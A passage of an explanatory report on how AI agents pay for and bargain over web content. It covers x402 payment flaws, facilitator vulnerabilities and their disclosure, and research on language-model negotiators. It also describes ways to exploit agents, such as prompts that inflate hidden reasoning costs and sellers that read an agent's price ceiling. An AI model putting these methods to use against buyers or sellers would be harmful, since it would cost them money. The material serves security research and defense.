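The seller can therefore reduce one factor only by raising the other. Suppose a reply costs the newspaper between 0.1 and 10 cents, so that *Θ* is 99:

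| Price | Honest buyer's overpayment | Seller's cost relative to the price, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | none (1×) | 100× |
| 1 cent | 10× | 10× |
| 10 cents | 100× | 1× |

The middle row is the best compromise, with both factors equal to 10, the square root of 100. In general, at least one factor must be √(1 + *Θ*) or more, however the seller sets the price. This minimum is the square-root gap, and it shrinks only if *Θ* does. For example, if the newspaper caps hidden tokens at three times the visible ones, the gap falls to 2.

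The theorem concerns the worst case for a single reply. A seller with thousands of honest customers can charge the average cost and break even, as long as few buyers deliberately choose expensive questions. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how far buyers can push the cost up. Ling and colleagues estimate that the seller's cost could reach 35 to 3,213 times the price across ten commercial models. These figures are projections because the researchers couldn't see the models' thinking and relied on published research to estimate it. They measured a 226-fold increase in visible output on five of the models. They also found that 15 to 25 percent of ordinary prompts increased thinking more than fivefold, so a seller can't treat every expensive question as an attack.

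Many x402 sellers may already be exposed. Ling and colleagues found up to 2,835 listed services that charge a fixed price, with a median of one cent, for work of varying cost. In tests, their proposed defenses cut the cost of reasoning per call by 47 percent and reduced the cost an attacker could impose from 8.7 times to 0.9 times what the attacker spent. A site that delivers finished articles doesn't have this problem, because sending the tram story costs about the same whatever the agent asked.

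The newspaper could bill for hidden tokens directly, but the agent would have to trust the newspaper's count. x402's "upto" scheme lets the agent cap the total, which limits any overcharge but doesn't show whether one occurred. Ling and colleagues cite CoIn, an auditing method that checks reported counts of hidden tokens and detects 94.7 percent of inflated counts.

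## Payment without delivery and delivery without payment

Even after the newspaper and the assistant's operator agree on what one cent buys, the agent may pay and get no article, or get the article without paying. An exchange is fair if both sides get what they agreed to or neither does. *A402* (2026), a proposed alternative to x402, makes this a technical requirement that a payment become final if and only if the seller has carried out the request and delivered the result. x402 doesn't guarantee this. The studies showing where x402 falls short tested systems with posted prices or metered charges, without bargaining.

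### Why one side has to go first

A server can send the tram story within milliseconds, but the payment takes longer. In tests by Ling and colleagues, the median settlement on the blockchain Arbitrum took 1.1 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 2.3 seconds. Until the payment settles, the newspaper knows only that the agent signed a valid authorization and had enough money when the facilitator checked. The money may leave the agent's wallet before then, or the authorization may expire.

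If a newspaper's server delivers an article before payment settles, the newspaper risks not being paid. If it waits for settlement, the agent bears the risk that the server crashes or returns the wrong page after taking the money.

x402 has no chargebacks like those on cards, and Ling and colleagues note that its documentation leaves refunds to the seller. A refund is therefore a second payment that the newspaper chooses to make. Few people would dispute a one-cent card charge either, so the missing chargeback matters less for a single article than for an assistant that buys thousands a day from sellers it doesn't know.

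### Five guarantees

From x402's specification, earlier research and vendors' documentation, Ling and colleagues derived five guarantees that a secure x402 system should provide. For the tram story, they are:

1. **Right payee.** If the server delivers the story, the blockchain contains a confirmed transfer from the agent's wallet to the newspaper's.
2. **Enough money.** The transfer covers the price.
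3. **Tied to the resource.** A payment for the tram story opens only the tram story.
4. **Single use.** The payment opens it only once.
5. **No costly work before the funds are secure.** The server starts expensive computing only after the payment has settled or someone has locked the money.

These guarantees mostly protect the seller. A newspaper that took the cent and sent nothing would satisfy all five, so they cover only half of fair exchange. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies a test that works in both directions, requiring the number of deliveries to equal the number of settlements.

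Ling and colleagues also traced each failure to the protocol, a software library, or a deployment. A flaw in the protocol affects every implementation that follows it correctly. A flaw in a library affects only the sellers who use that library, and a deployment flaw comes from how a seller or facilitator has set up its service.

| Guarantee | What goes wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
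| Right payee | The server delivers, but the facilitator has reached its settlement limit and rejects the payment | Deployment |
| Enough money | Simultaneous requests all rely on the same spending limit | Protocol ("upto" scheme only) |
| Tied to the resource | A payment for one article opens another at the same price | Protocol |
| Single use | Several simultaneous requests succeed with one payment | Library |
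| No costly work first | The server computes an answer before the money is secure | Protocol ("upto" scheme) and deployment |

The second and fifth failures mainly affect sellers of computed answers. In one test, a buyer had authorized at most one cent, but an AI service answered 50 simultaneous requests with output worth 4.7 cents and collected 0.1 cents. In another, the service again answered all 50 requests, but the facilitator settled only five payments because of its default rate limit. A newspaper that sells finished articles loses less, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to send and the newspaper loses a sale only if the agent would otherwise have paid.

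### A payment for one article that opens another

Suppose the tram story and an investigation of the city council each cost one cent, and the agent signs a payment for the tram story. Because the signed data doesn't identify the article, the newspaper's server may accept the same payment for the investigation. In all 100 of Ling and colleagues' test rounds, a payment for one resource gave access to another at the same price. None of the four official Coinbase libraries they examined effectively checked for this. The Java library compared the requested address with one in the payment message, but the buyer's signature doesn't cover that part.

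The newspaper still gets its cent. If any agent may buy either article, the swap does little harm beyond distorting the sales figures. The swap matters more if the investigation has conditions, for example that buyers must have agreed not to train on it. A server that treats any valid payment as permission would not enforce that condition. The newspaper can prevent this by checking the investigation's conditions again when the paid request arrives. It could also give each article its own wallet address, since the signature does cover the payee, but it would then have thousands of wallets to manage.

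In June 2026, Ling and colleagues went through Coinbase's public catalog and found that 331 of 868 hosts, or 38 percent, offered several resources at the same price. On 91 of those hosts, a single payment could open any of at least ten resources. These figures measure exposure rather than theft, because the researchers didn't test other companies' services, and many of the resources may have no special conditions to evade.

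### One payment, several deliveries

The blockchain lets each authorization move money only once, but it doesn't stop a server from delivering several times before the transfer settles. Ling and colleagues sent their own server 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests, with one payment per round, and the server delivered twice in 6 percent of rounds. Li and colleagues found a much larger failure at a live endpoint that accepts test money. In the round with the most deliveries, 1,000 requests with one payment of a tenth of a cent produced 248 deliveries. The 6 percent rate is probably the better guide to ordinary risk because that test used Coinbase's own facilitator. The 248 deliveries show how badly a server can fail if it keeps no record of used payments.

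Software often repeats a request when the reply is slow, so even an honest agent may receive the tram story twice for one cent. The second copy costs the newspaper nothing, but a seller of computed answers would do the work twice.

Caches can also deliver paid pages without payment. Li and colleagues tested nginx, a widely used web server, with caching on and no instruction to keep paid pages out of the cache. All 1,000 unpaid requests received a stored copy. Adding a header that forbids shared storage reduced this to zero. None of the three libraries they audited adds the header automatically, and one live endpoint let a content delivery network serve paid pages for free.

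A server can also deliver too early, because a blockchain occasionally replaces its most recent blocks and may erase a payment that seemed complete. In Li and colleagues' simulation, up to 5.18 percent of deliveries went unpaid for this reason, but that figure mostly reflects their assumption of a 5 percent chance of replacement. They saw no replacements on the public test network. Waiting for three further blocks took 6 seconds, and twelve took 25. Neither wait makes sense for the tram story, since even a 5 percent risk would cost the newspaper an average of only a twentieth of a cent per sale.

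### Charged but refused

An agent can also pay and get nothing. x402's usual transfer method lets anyone who holds a signed authorization submit it to the blockchain. In a test by Li and colleagues, someone other than the facilitator submitted the transfer first. The money reached the seller, but the facilitator's attempt failed because the authorization had already been used, so the server refused the request with a 402. An outsider gains no money this way, because the signature fixes the payee. An honest newspaper could check the blockchain for the transfer before refusing and, if it finds the transfer, deliver the article only once.

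The same thing can happen by accident. Ling and colleagues describe facilitators that stop waiting before the blockchain confirms a transfer. The facilitator reports a failure, the server withholds the tram story, and the cent arrives a moment later. If the agent signs a new payment and tries again, it pays two cents for one article.

### Flaws in the facilitators

Wang and colleagues tested the 15 facilitators that handle 99 percent of x402 transactions. They wrote eight security rules, four about recognizing valid payments and four about limiting what a facilitator will execute and pay for. Their testing tool first determined which blockchains and signature types each facilitator supported. It then altered valid payments, for instance by changing the amount or recipient, and compared the facilitator's responses with what happened on the blockchain.

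The tests revealed 49 rule violations. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and at least one facilitator broke each rule. Fourteen failed to filter out payments that were pointless or unlikely to settle, such as transfers of zero, and 14 failed to check payments again just before submitting them. From the violations, Wang and colleagues identified 31 new vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Main loser | Demonstrated | High risk, not fully tested |
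|---|---|---|---|
| Free shopping: the buyer gets content without paying | Seller | 2 | 10 |
| Service denial: failing payments use up the facilitator's resources | Facilitator and its customers | 0 | 15 |
| Gas abuse: the facilitator pays for unrelated blockchain operations | Facilitator | 3 | 0 |
| Asset theft: the facilitator's own funds are at risk | Facilitator | 1 | 0 |

The researchers demonstrated attacks in six of the 31 cases. In the other 25, they found the conditions for an attack but didn't carry it out, mostly to avoid harming others. Many of the ten high-risk free-shopping cases would cost a seller money only if its server delivers before settlement. The six demonstrated cases are still serious for companies that process payments. In the asset-theft case, one of the busiest facilitators would use its own wallet to execute a transaction chosen by an attacker.

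A newspaper can't easily avoid a faulty facilitator if its software supports only one. Wang and colleagues observed 53,576 sellers' servers, and more than 93 percent of them used a single facilitator.

Known losses are small so far. Failed settlements had cost facilitators about $5,800 in blockchain fees by late December 2025. More than half of the failures on Base involved authorizations that the payer had already used or canceled, which could mean abuse or automatic retries. Losses to sellers are harder to measure because an unpaid delivery leaves no record on the blockchain.

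### Repairs and their costs

The three studies propose repairs for most of these failures, and each has a cost:

| Repair | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Include the full request in the payment signature | A payment for one article opening another | A new signature format for agents and sellers |
| Record each payment before delivering | Several deliveries for one payment | About 12 milliseconds per request, and a record that all the machines involved can share |
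| Deliver only after settlement | Unpaid delivery | A wait of a second or more; computing still goes to waste if the payment fails |
| Lock the buyer's money before starting work | Unpaid computing | Extra blockchain fees and delay |
| Turn requests away when the facilitator can't settle more payments | Unpaid delivery at busy times | Lost sales |
| Let only a facilitator named by the buyer settle | An outsider using up the payment | Less freedom to switch facilitators if one fails |
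| Forbid shared storage of paid pages | Free copies from a cache | More work for the seller's own server |

The first repair is the hardest to introduce. The USDC contract checks a transfer signature against a fixed list of fields, so new agent software alone can't add the article to that list. A change to x402 also needs support from the x402 Foundation, which now oversees the protocol. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the x402 Foundation, says 40 organizations have joined, including Coinbase and Cloudflare.

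Ling and colleagues tested a combination of defenses that doesn't include this repair. The defenses reject reused payments, charge for hidden tokens and settle at intervals during long answers. None of 500 attempted attacks succeeded. The defenses added 28 milliseconds to a typical request, reduced peak capacity by 8.3 percent and raised gas by 29.5 percent. Since gas equals 10 to 26 percent of a one-cent price, the increase would take another 3 to 8 percent of the newspaper's cent, but it would be negligible for a seller of expensive AI answers.

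None of these repairs protects the agent from a newspaper that takes the money and sends nothing. *A402* addresses that problem with secure hardware that ties payment to delivery. Sellers would need that hardware, buyers would have to trust its manufacturer, and both would have to adopt a new protocol. The hardware also couldn't check whether the article explains the council's vote.

The other approach is to offer refunds. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable payments for purchases with delayed delivery, and the x402r service adds refunds by holding the money in escrow. Someone then has to decide whether the seller delivered, which for the tram story could easily cost more than the cent in dispute.

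### What vendors have fixed

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to 14 of the 15 facilitators in January 2026; the fifteenth had no practical way to receive a confidential report. By February 6, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six distinct vulnerabilities and fixed some of them. Four Pillars' *Centralized Responsibility Is All x402 Needs* also describes some repairs as complete and others as underway. Ling and colleagues reported the flaws they found to Coinbase in November 2025 and to the payment company Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues reported theirs to Coinbase. Neither group describes a response.

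In March 2026, x402's developers updated the official software with a cache that stores Solana payments for 120 seconds, so that a facilitator can reject duplicates. According to GitLab's database of security advisories, version 2.3.0 of the Python library fixed a flaw that affected sellers paid on Solana, probably the same one the cache addresses. Ling and colleagues consider the cache a partial repair and recommend similar protection on Base. Because the cache is held in one machine's memory, it may also miss a duplicate that reaches another machine.

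*Coinbase x402*, an audit of Coinbase's payment contracts by the security firm Cantina, lists seven findings, all fixed. One concerned the "upto" contract, where the buyer's signature didn't cover the final amount. Li and colleagues found that this contract accepts a settlement only from the facilitator the buyer has named, while the contract for exact prices accepted one from anyone. A second Cantina audit, *Coinbase*, covers new contracts for settling payments in batches. Coinbase fixed nine of the twelve findings and acknowledged the other three.

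The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw* (2026) describes three more flaws that emerged in October 2026, all since patched. One could have let a malicious seller take the full token balance of an agent that signs payments automatically, and another let buyers on Solana bypass payment. Keeping a small wallet balance would have limited the loss from the first flaw. Similar reports have appeared for a year, so these patches are weak evidence that no serious flaws remain.

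### One company that both sides trust

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl avoids several of these failures because Cloudflare handles both delivery and billing. Each charge is for a page Cloudflare has delivered, so the agent can't use one payment for several deliveries or swap one article for another. The agent doesn't have to wait for a blockchain transaction, and Cloudflare can correct a mistake before it sends the daily bill.

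Under daily billing, the operator receives articles before it pays, so someone else bears the loss if its card fails. Cloudflare can close that operator's account, whereas an x402 buyer can open another anonymous wallet. A stolen signature reused under Pay Per Crawl could add charges to the operator's bill, while a stolen payment reused under x402 gives away the newspaper's content. Pay Per Crawl also counts a delivery as successful if the server returns code 200, so a newspaper that sends an apology page with that code may still earn its cent.

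Both sides also have to trust Cloudflare's count, although each can check it against its own records. A newspaper that chooses x402 to avoid depending on Cloudflare will probably depend on a large facilitator instead, unless it checks the blockchain itself. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator operator appeared to settle payments for 195 of 263 active sellers on Base, or 74 percent. A facilitator can't redirect the agent's cent, but it can wrongly report that the cent has arrived.

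## Bargaining between language-model agents

Neither Pay Per Crawl nor x402 lets the assistant respond to a price with a lower offer. But language models can haggle, and researchers have recorded hundreds of thousands of their negotiations over used furniture, supply contracts, houses and abstract sums of money. None of these involved web content. How far the results apply to the tram story depends on what determines the outcome of a bargain.

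### What settles a bargain

Suppose the tram story is worth 5 cents to the assistant's operator and the newspaper can serve it at no cost. Any price between 0 and 5 cents leaves both sides better off than no sale. Economists call this range the zone of possible agreement. The price the two sides settle on within it depends on how much each loses by waiting and what each could get elsewhere.

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled how delay affects bargaining. In his model, two sides take turns making offers, with no deadline, until one accepts. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by an amount that depends on a side's discount factor. A side with a factor of 0.9 loses 10 percent of the remaining value per round, so a higher factor means more patience. In this example, the newspaper's server has a factor of 0.9, the agent has a factor of 0.8, and both sides know these numbers.

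Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Call the server's asking price *x* and the agent's counteroffer *y*. The agent accepts *x* if it would gain no more by refusing and buying at *y* one round later:

5 − *x* = 0.8 × (5 − *y*).

The server accepts *y* if that is worth as much as getting *x* one round later:

*y* = 0.9 × *x*.

Putting the second equation into the first gives 5 − *x* = 4 − 0.72*x*, so *x* is 1/0.28, or about 3.6 cents. If the server proposes first, it asks for 3.6 cents and the agent accepts at once. If the agent proposes first, the price is 3.2 cents. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the general formula for the first proposer's share:

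(1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁ × *δ*₂),

where *δ*₁ is the proposer's discount factor and *δ*₂ is the other side's. Here it gives the server 0.2/0.28, or 71 percent of the 5 cents.

Now suppose the agent can also buy a lawful copy from a library for 2 cents. That copy is its outside option, meaning what it gets if it walks away. Buying from the library would leave the operator 3 cents better off, while paying the newspaper 3.6 cents would leave it only 1.4 cents better off. The agent therefore refuses to pay the newspaper more than 2 cents, and the newspaper's price falls to 2 cents. It falls no further because the agent can't pay less elsewhere. A library copy at 4 cents would not affect the newspaper's price, since the agent would already be paying only 3.6 cents.

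Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 exaggerate how much two programs lose by waiting, because the story doesn't lose a tenth of its value in the second it takes to exchange another offer. If both factors are equal and close to 1, the formula gives each side about half, or 2.5 cents. Another round does add a computing cost, but this is a fixed amount rather than a percentage. In the fixed-cost version of Rubinstein's model, the side with the lower cost takes everything if it proposes first. A server that proposes first and replies with a simple rule could therefore get the full 5 cents from an agent that pays for a language-model call with every reply. If the library offered a copy for 2 cents, the price would still fall to 2 cents.

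These results assume that each side knows the other's limits. Normally neither does, and each can gain by misstating its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that under these conditions no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy (cited in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, 2026). Bargaining may recover some sales that a posted price loses, but it will lose others.

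### Nine models and a theoretical benchmark

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested how closely language models follow this kind of theory. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They have up to ten rounds, know each other's discount factors, and get nothing if they fail to agree.

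The project covered 9,840 negotiations by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The main results come from 2,160 of these, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The models agreed in 98.9 percent of cases and took 2.98 rounds on average, while agents that followed the theory exactly would have taken 1.25. The contracts captured 95.4 percent of the profit available to the two sides together. When Liang and Xu subtracted the cost of delay, the share fell to 66.2 percent, but the size of this drop depends on the discount factors they assigned, which went as low as 0.4.

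The weakest models often signed contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate was 19.2 percent for the weakest model from each company, 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. Two older models that don't reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, account for nearly all the failures. The third model in the weakest tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason, and its rate was 2.9 percent. The 19.2 percent figure is therefore much too high for an operator that uses a recent reasoning model.

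How the two sides divided the profit depended on the company that made the model:

| Provider | Buyer's share when a model faces its own copy (average of three models) | Strongest model's share as buyer against other providers | Strongest model's share as seller against other providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 55% | 43% |
| Google | 50% | 67% | 48% |
| Alibaba | 70% | 60% | 27% |

The first column can be misleading. Alibaba's models did well as buyers against copies of themselves largely because they conceded so much as sellers. Against other companies' models, Google's strongest model was both the best buyer and the best seller.

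In Liang and Xu's statistical comparison, which left out the provider, patience affected the split of the profit more than any other variable. When the buyer had a discount factor of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, the buyer got 40 percent of the profit. With the discount factors reversed, it got 71 percent. The theory predicted 13 and 91 percent, so the results shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, but all the variables in the comparison together explained only 15 percent of the total variation.

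The discount factor in these tests was a number in the prompt, so an operator can tell its agent to act more patient than the operator is. Liang and Xu found that a well-chosen setting raised the principal's profit. If both sides exaggerate their patience, they may just haggle for longer.

Agents also tended toward even splits in a competition where they divided sums of money and haggled over prices. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a program that follows fixed rules and never calls a language model. They used its game records to estimate the smallest share that opposing agents would accept. In one typical setting, where their program had a discount factor of 0.95, the estimate was about 52 percent for opponents who lost nothing by waiting and 28 percent for opponents with a discount factor of 0.8. Rubinstein's formula for open-ended negotiation would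 give those opponents 100 and 17 percent. When they replayed past games with a version that used only the theoretical solution, it scored clearly worse than their final program, which also accounted for what opponents usually accept.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for their owners. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then listed the goods on Slack and haggled over them without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In the run whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller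 model, instead.

Many items sold in more than one run, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. It estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 12 to 13 percent of the average price of $20.05. In the most striking case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Haggling may not account for the whole difference, because the estimates cover only completed sales and, as Anthropic notes, Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

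Participants then rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06, and Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The averages alone can't establish this, since deals that seemed unfair to the buyer and deals that seemed unfair to the seller would cancel out. Participants also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. This sample is too small to show whether people missed the disadvantage entirely or noticed it slightly.

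### Whether the stronger model wins

Anthropic's results suggest that more capable models get better prices. Liang and Xu accept this for models from the same company but deny that it holds when comparing models from different companies.

In both studies, the stronger of two models from the same company did better. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5.2 got 65 percent of the profit as the seller and 52 percent as the buyer. Project Deal compared only two Claude models, so its results can't contradict a finding about models from rival companies.

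Liang and Xu base that finding mainly on the poor performance of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as a seller. Qwen3-Max doesn't seem to have misunderstood the task, because when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, its contracts were about as efficient as GPT-5.2's. But three companies' top models are a small sample, and calling them equally capable is partly a judgment about where each sits in its company's product line.

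A larger comparison supports Liang and Xu. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, had 13 models bargain over a price against the same simulated opponents, 1,800 times each. All but one of the models closed at least 95 percent of the deals that were possible. They differed much more in how much of the available gain they captured:

| Negotiator | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|
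| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| Fixed rule: concede 30 percent of the remaining distance each time | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% |

A very weak model bargains worse than a one-line rule. Among capable models, general ability does not reliably predict how well they bargain. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat the much more powerful GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the version before it. Assistant operators should therefore test how well their models bargain instead of assuming that the newest one bargains best.

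Bargaining style probably explains much of the difference. In 15,000 negotiations among five models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful seller opened far above its cost and then lowered its price in measured steps. It captured the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did poorly on both measures. Stronger models did about equally well on cheap and expensive items, while weaker ones did well only on expensive items, where the wide gap between the two sides' limits left room for mistakes.

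### Instructions and tone

The largest set of negotiations comes from a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated over furniture, a rental contract and a job offer (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The final version of the study covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants, according to Liang and Xu. All the agents ran on the same model, so the differences between them came mainly from their instructions.

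Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and did better overall, but earned less per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they closed but deadlocked more often. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent that was told to use "ruthless tactics" and did poorly because the other agents kept walking away. These findings are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones.

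In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. The two results may differ because competitors refined detailed strategies over several rounds, while Anthropic's employees mostly made a remark or two in an interview of under ten minutes. Anthropic could also have missed a moderate effect because only 69 people took part.

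### Models that ignore their own leverage

An agent with a good alternative should get a better price, but only if it uses that alternative. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested this with the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human negotiators typically settled at $230,000. Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models bargain with their own copies in six scenarios that varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced.

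These changes mostly had little effect on the price, which depended more on which model was bargaining. When the models had background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, while GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. The median for o4-mini moved in the wrong direction, from $226,300 when the seller had the advantage to $235,000 when the buyer did.

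The test of alternatives is less convincing than the test of time pressure. A seller's lowest acceptable price normally reflects its best alternative, but the limits stayed the same when the alternatives improved. An alternative that is no better than the expected deal also shouldn't affect the price, as with the 4-cent library copy. Time pressure should have mattered regardless, but the models didn't respond to it either. Liang and Xu's larger models did respond to patience, perhaps because they received it as a number along with the formula for its effect.

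Little is known yet about whether stronger models make good use of an outside option. Liang and Xu set both sides' outside options to zero, and so did Zhang and colleagues. Project Deal's agents could turn to other buyers and sellers, but Anthropic didn't measure how much this affected prices.

### Haggling over a one-cent article

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes that a creator's agent answer requests for content with terms, such as 10 cents for commercial use, which the other side's agent could accept or counter. The paper is a legal proposal and reports no experiment. The tram story differs from the goods in the studies in three ways that could affect how the proposal would work: the newspaper can copy its article for free, each sale is tiny and one of many, and an operator can scrape the page instead of buying the article.

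Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose each reply in a negotiation uses 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. At the prices Bergemann and colleagues list, a reply costs 0.48 cents with GPT-4.1 and 0.065 cents with DeepSeek-V3. If both sides reply three times, as in Liang and Xu's average negotiation, the total is 2.9 cents with GPT-4.1 and 0.39 cents with DeepSeek-V3. If a newspaper would accept 0.2 cents and an agent would pay 0.5, a deal gains them 0.3 cents between them, which is less than the cost of negotiating even with the cheaper model.

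People face the same problem. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of 25 million eBay negotiations in which buyers and sellers behaved differently over cheap items because haggling takes a fixed amount of effort. A content server also deals with far more buyers than an eBay seller. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) assumes that a seller with many buyers can't negotiate at length with each of them.

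Fixed rules could make haggling cheap enough to be practical. Srivastava and Aqlan's program typically chose a move in less than a millisecond and incurred no model fees. It played 117,280 games across the competition's three game types, and its account finished 26th of 71. A newspaper and an operator could each run a similar program.

Language models are better used to negotiate once for many articles. At a gain of 0.3 cents per article, the 2.9-cent negotiation pays for itself after ten articles. Two agents could negotiate a small newspaper's monthly license at a cost of a few cents, so Archer and colleagues' argument that negotiated bulk licenses don't scale to small publishers may apply only to negotiations between people. A monthly license of about $20 would be close to the average price in Project Deal, which would make Anthropic's results much more relevant. The side with the weaker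 model, whether the newspaper or the operator, might then lose two or three dollars a month on each such contract.

Because the newspaper can copy the tram story for free, assistants don't have to outbid one another for it, whereas several bidders in Project Deal pushed up the price of a lab-grown ruby. Free copying also makes almost any price look better than no sale, although the newspaper may still lose something by selling. If one AI answer in ten replaces a visit that would have earned 2 cents from advertising, each sale costs the newspaper 0.2 cents on average.

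Repeat sales still give the newspaper a reason to hold firm. An operator that gets one article for half a cent will expect the same price tomorrow. If it buys 1,000 articles a day, a half-cent concession costs the newspaper $5 a day. The seller of a folding bike doesn't have to consider later sales to the same buyer. Agreement rates near 99 percent therefore probably won't carry over to haggling over single articles, because a seller who will meet the same buyer again can do better by refusing a low offer.

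Repeated sales also let each side study the other. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's bargaining style changed little from one type of opponent to another. A server that recognizes an operator by its signature could compare thousands of negotiations and estimate the highest price the operator's model tends to accept. The operator can limit its losses by setting the price ceiling in ordinary code, outside the model, and lowering it when other sources are cheaper. The operator can also study the newspaper's concessions in the same way.

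The findings about warmth are the least likely to carry over, since a server that reads a price from a header does not respond to gratitude. Removing the conversation may also change the outcome, and an assistant may well bargain better if it sees only numbers. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 percent for GPT-5-mini, while two of Google's models shifted in favor of sellers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every model did worse when its opponent's messages contained useful hints about the opponent's position, apparently because friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

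Outside options will probably matter more for web content than bargaining skill. The facts of the council's vote may be available free in the official minutes, and other newspapers may sell similar stories. If the cheapest good substitute costs 2 cents, the newspaper and the assistant are bargaining over 2 cents instead of 5. GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5-mini, about 17 percent of the gain, would shrink from 0.85 cents to 0.34.

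The cap may be even lower for an operator willing to scrape. Suppose disguising a request costs 0.1 cents, and one page in 1,000 leads to a block or a legal claim that costs the operator $2. Scraping then costs an average of 0.1 + 200/1,000 = 0.3 cents a page, and the operator will pay no more than that, however well the newspaper's agent bargains. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the cap to 0.5 cents, so the newspaper would gain more from better detection than from a better negotiator.

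Bargaining also exposes the newspaper to a risk from scraping that none of these experiments tested. If its agent lowers the price for an operator that threatens to scrape the page, honest operators pay more than dishonest ones and have a reason to make the same threat. Operators gain nothing by making this threat to a server that posts one price for everyone.

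## How naive buyers are exploited

A naive buyer accepts deals it should refuse, such as paying for an empty page, paying more than other buyers do, or making a purchase its principal can't afford. An agent that pays 2 cents for a story it could have got for 1 is only a weak bargainer, because the purchase is still worth making if the story is worth 5 cents to its operator. A naive buyer can lose all the money in its wallet through repeated bad purchases, whereas a weak bargainer loses at most the gain from each deal.

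In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured both weak bargaining and naivety in agents that haggled over cars, electronics and houses. With DeepSeek-R1 as the seller, GPT-3.5 bargained weakly, paying about 2 percent more than another copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. GPT-3.5 was also naive, accepting deals above its principal's budget at a rate of 6.25 percent. Experiments on naive buyers have used groceries, restaurant meals, shoes and wholesale stock, but not news articles. Some of the results still apply to content servers, because an agent can accept a bad posted price without haggling.

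### Showing the ceiling before the price

Suppose a newspaper posts a price of one cent and an agent's request states a maximum of five cents. Under Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare still charges the agent one cent, because the site set its price before the request arrived. The agent's maximum affects only whether the sale happens, not the price.

Suppose the newspaper's server reads the agent's five-cent ceiling before it sets a price. It can quote five cents, and an agent that accepts any price up to its ceiling will pay. Over 1,000 articles a day, the operator spends $50 instead of $10. The operator would see nothing wrong in its records, because every purchase stayed within the ceiling.

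A flat price prevents a site from charging each agent its maximum, but only while the price is the same for every agent. Cloudflare's *FAQs* described a single price for all the crawlers a site charges, but Cloudflare's *Glossary* now includes "in-band pricing", which lets the site's server put a price in its response. If the agent's maximum reaches that server along with the request, the server could quote that amount. Operators must now sign the price header, which stops outsiders from changing the maximum but doesn't hide it from the seller.

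The agent can avoid the problem by asking for the price first and then offering exactly that amount, though this adds a round trip. An operator can check for the practice by stating different ceilings for the same article on different days. If the price changes with the ceiling, the server is probably using the ceiling to set it.

x402's "upto" scheme, which charges for measured use, also shows the seller the ceiling. In an example from Base, the buyer authorizes 10 cents and pays for 4 cents of use, but a dishonest seller could record 10. thirdweb's *Server Side* also explains that a merchant can collect several times on one signed payment until the total reaches the maximum. When an agent buys from a stranger, it should treat the maximum as the likely price. A finished article involves no use to measure, so an agent has little reason to accept "upto" for one.

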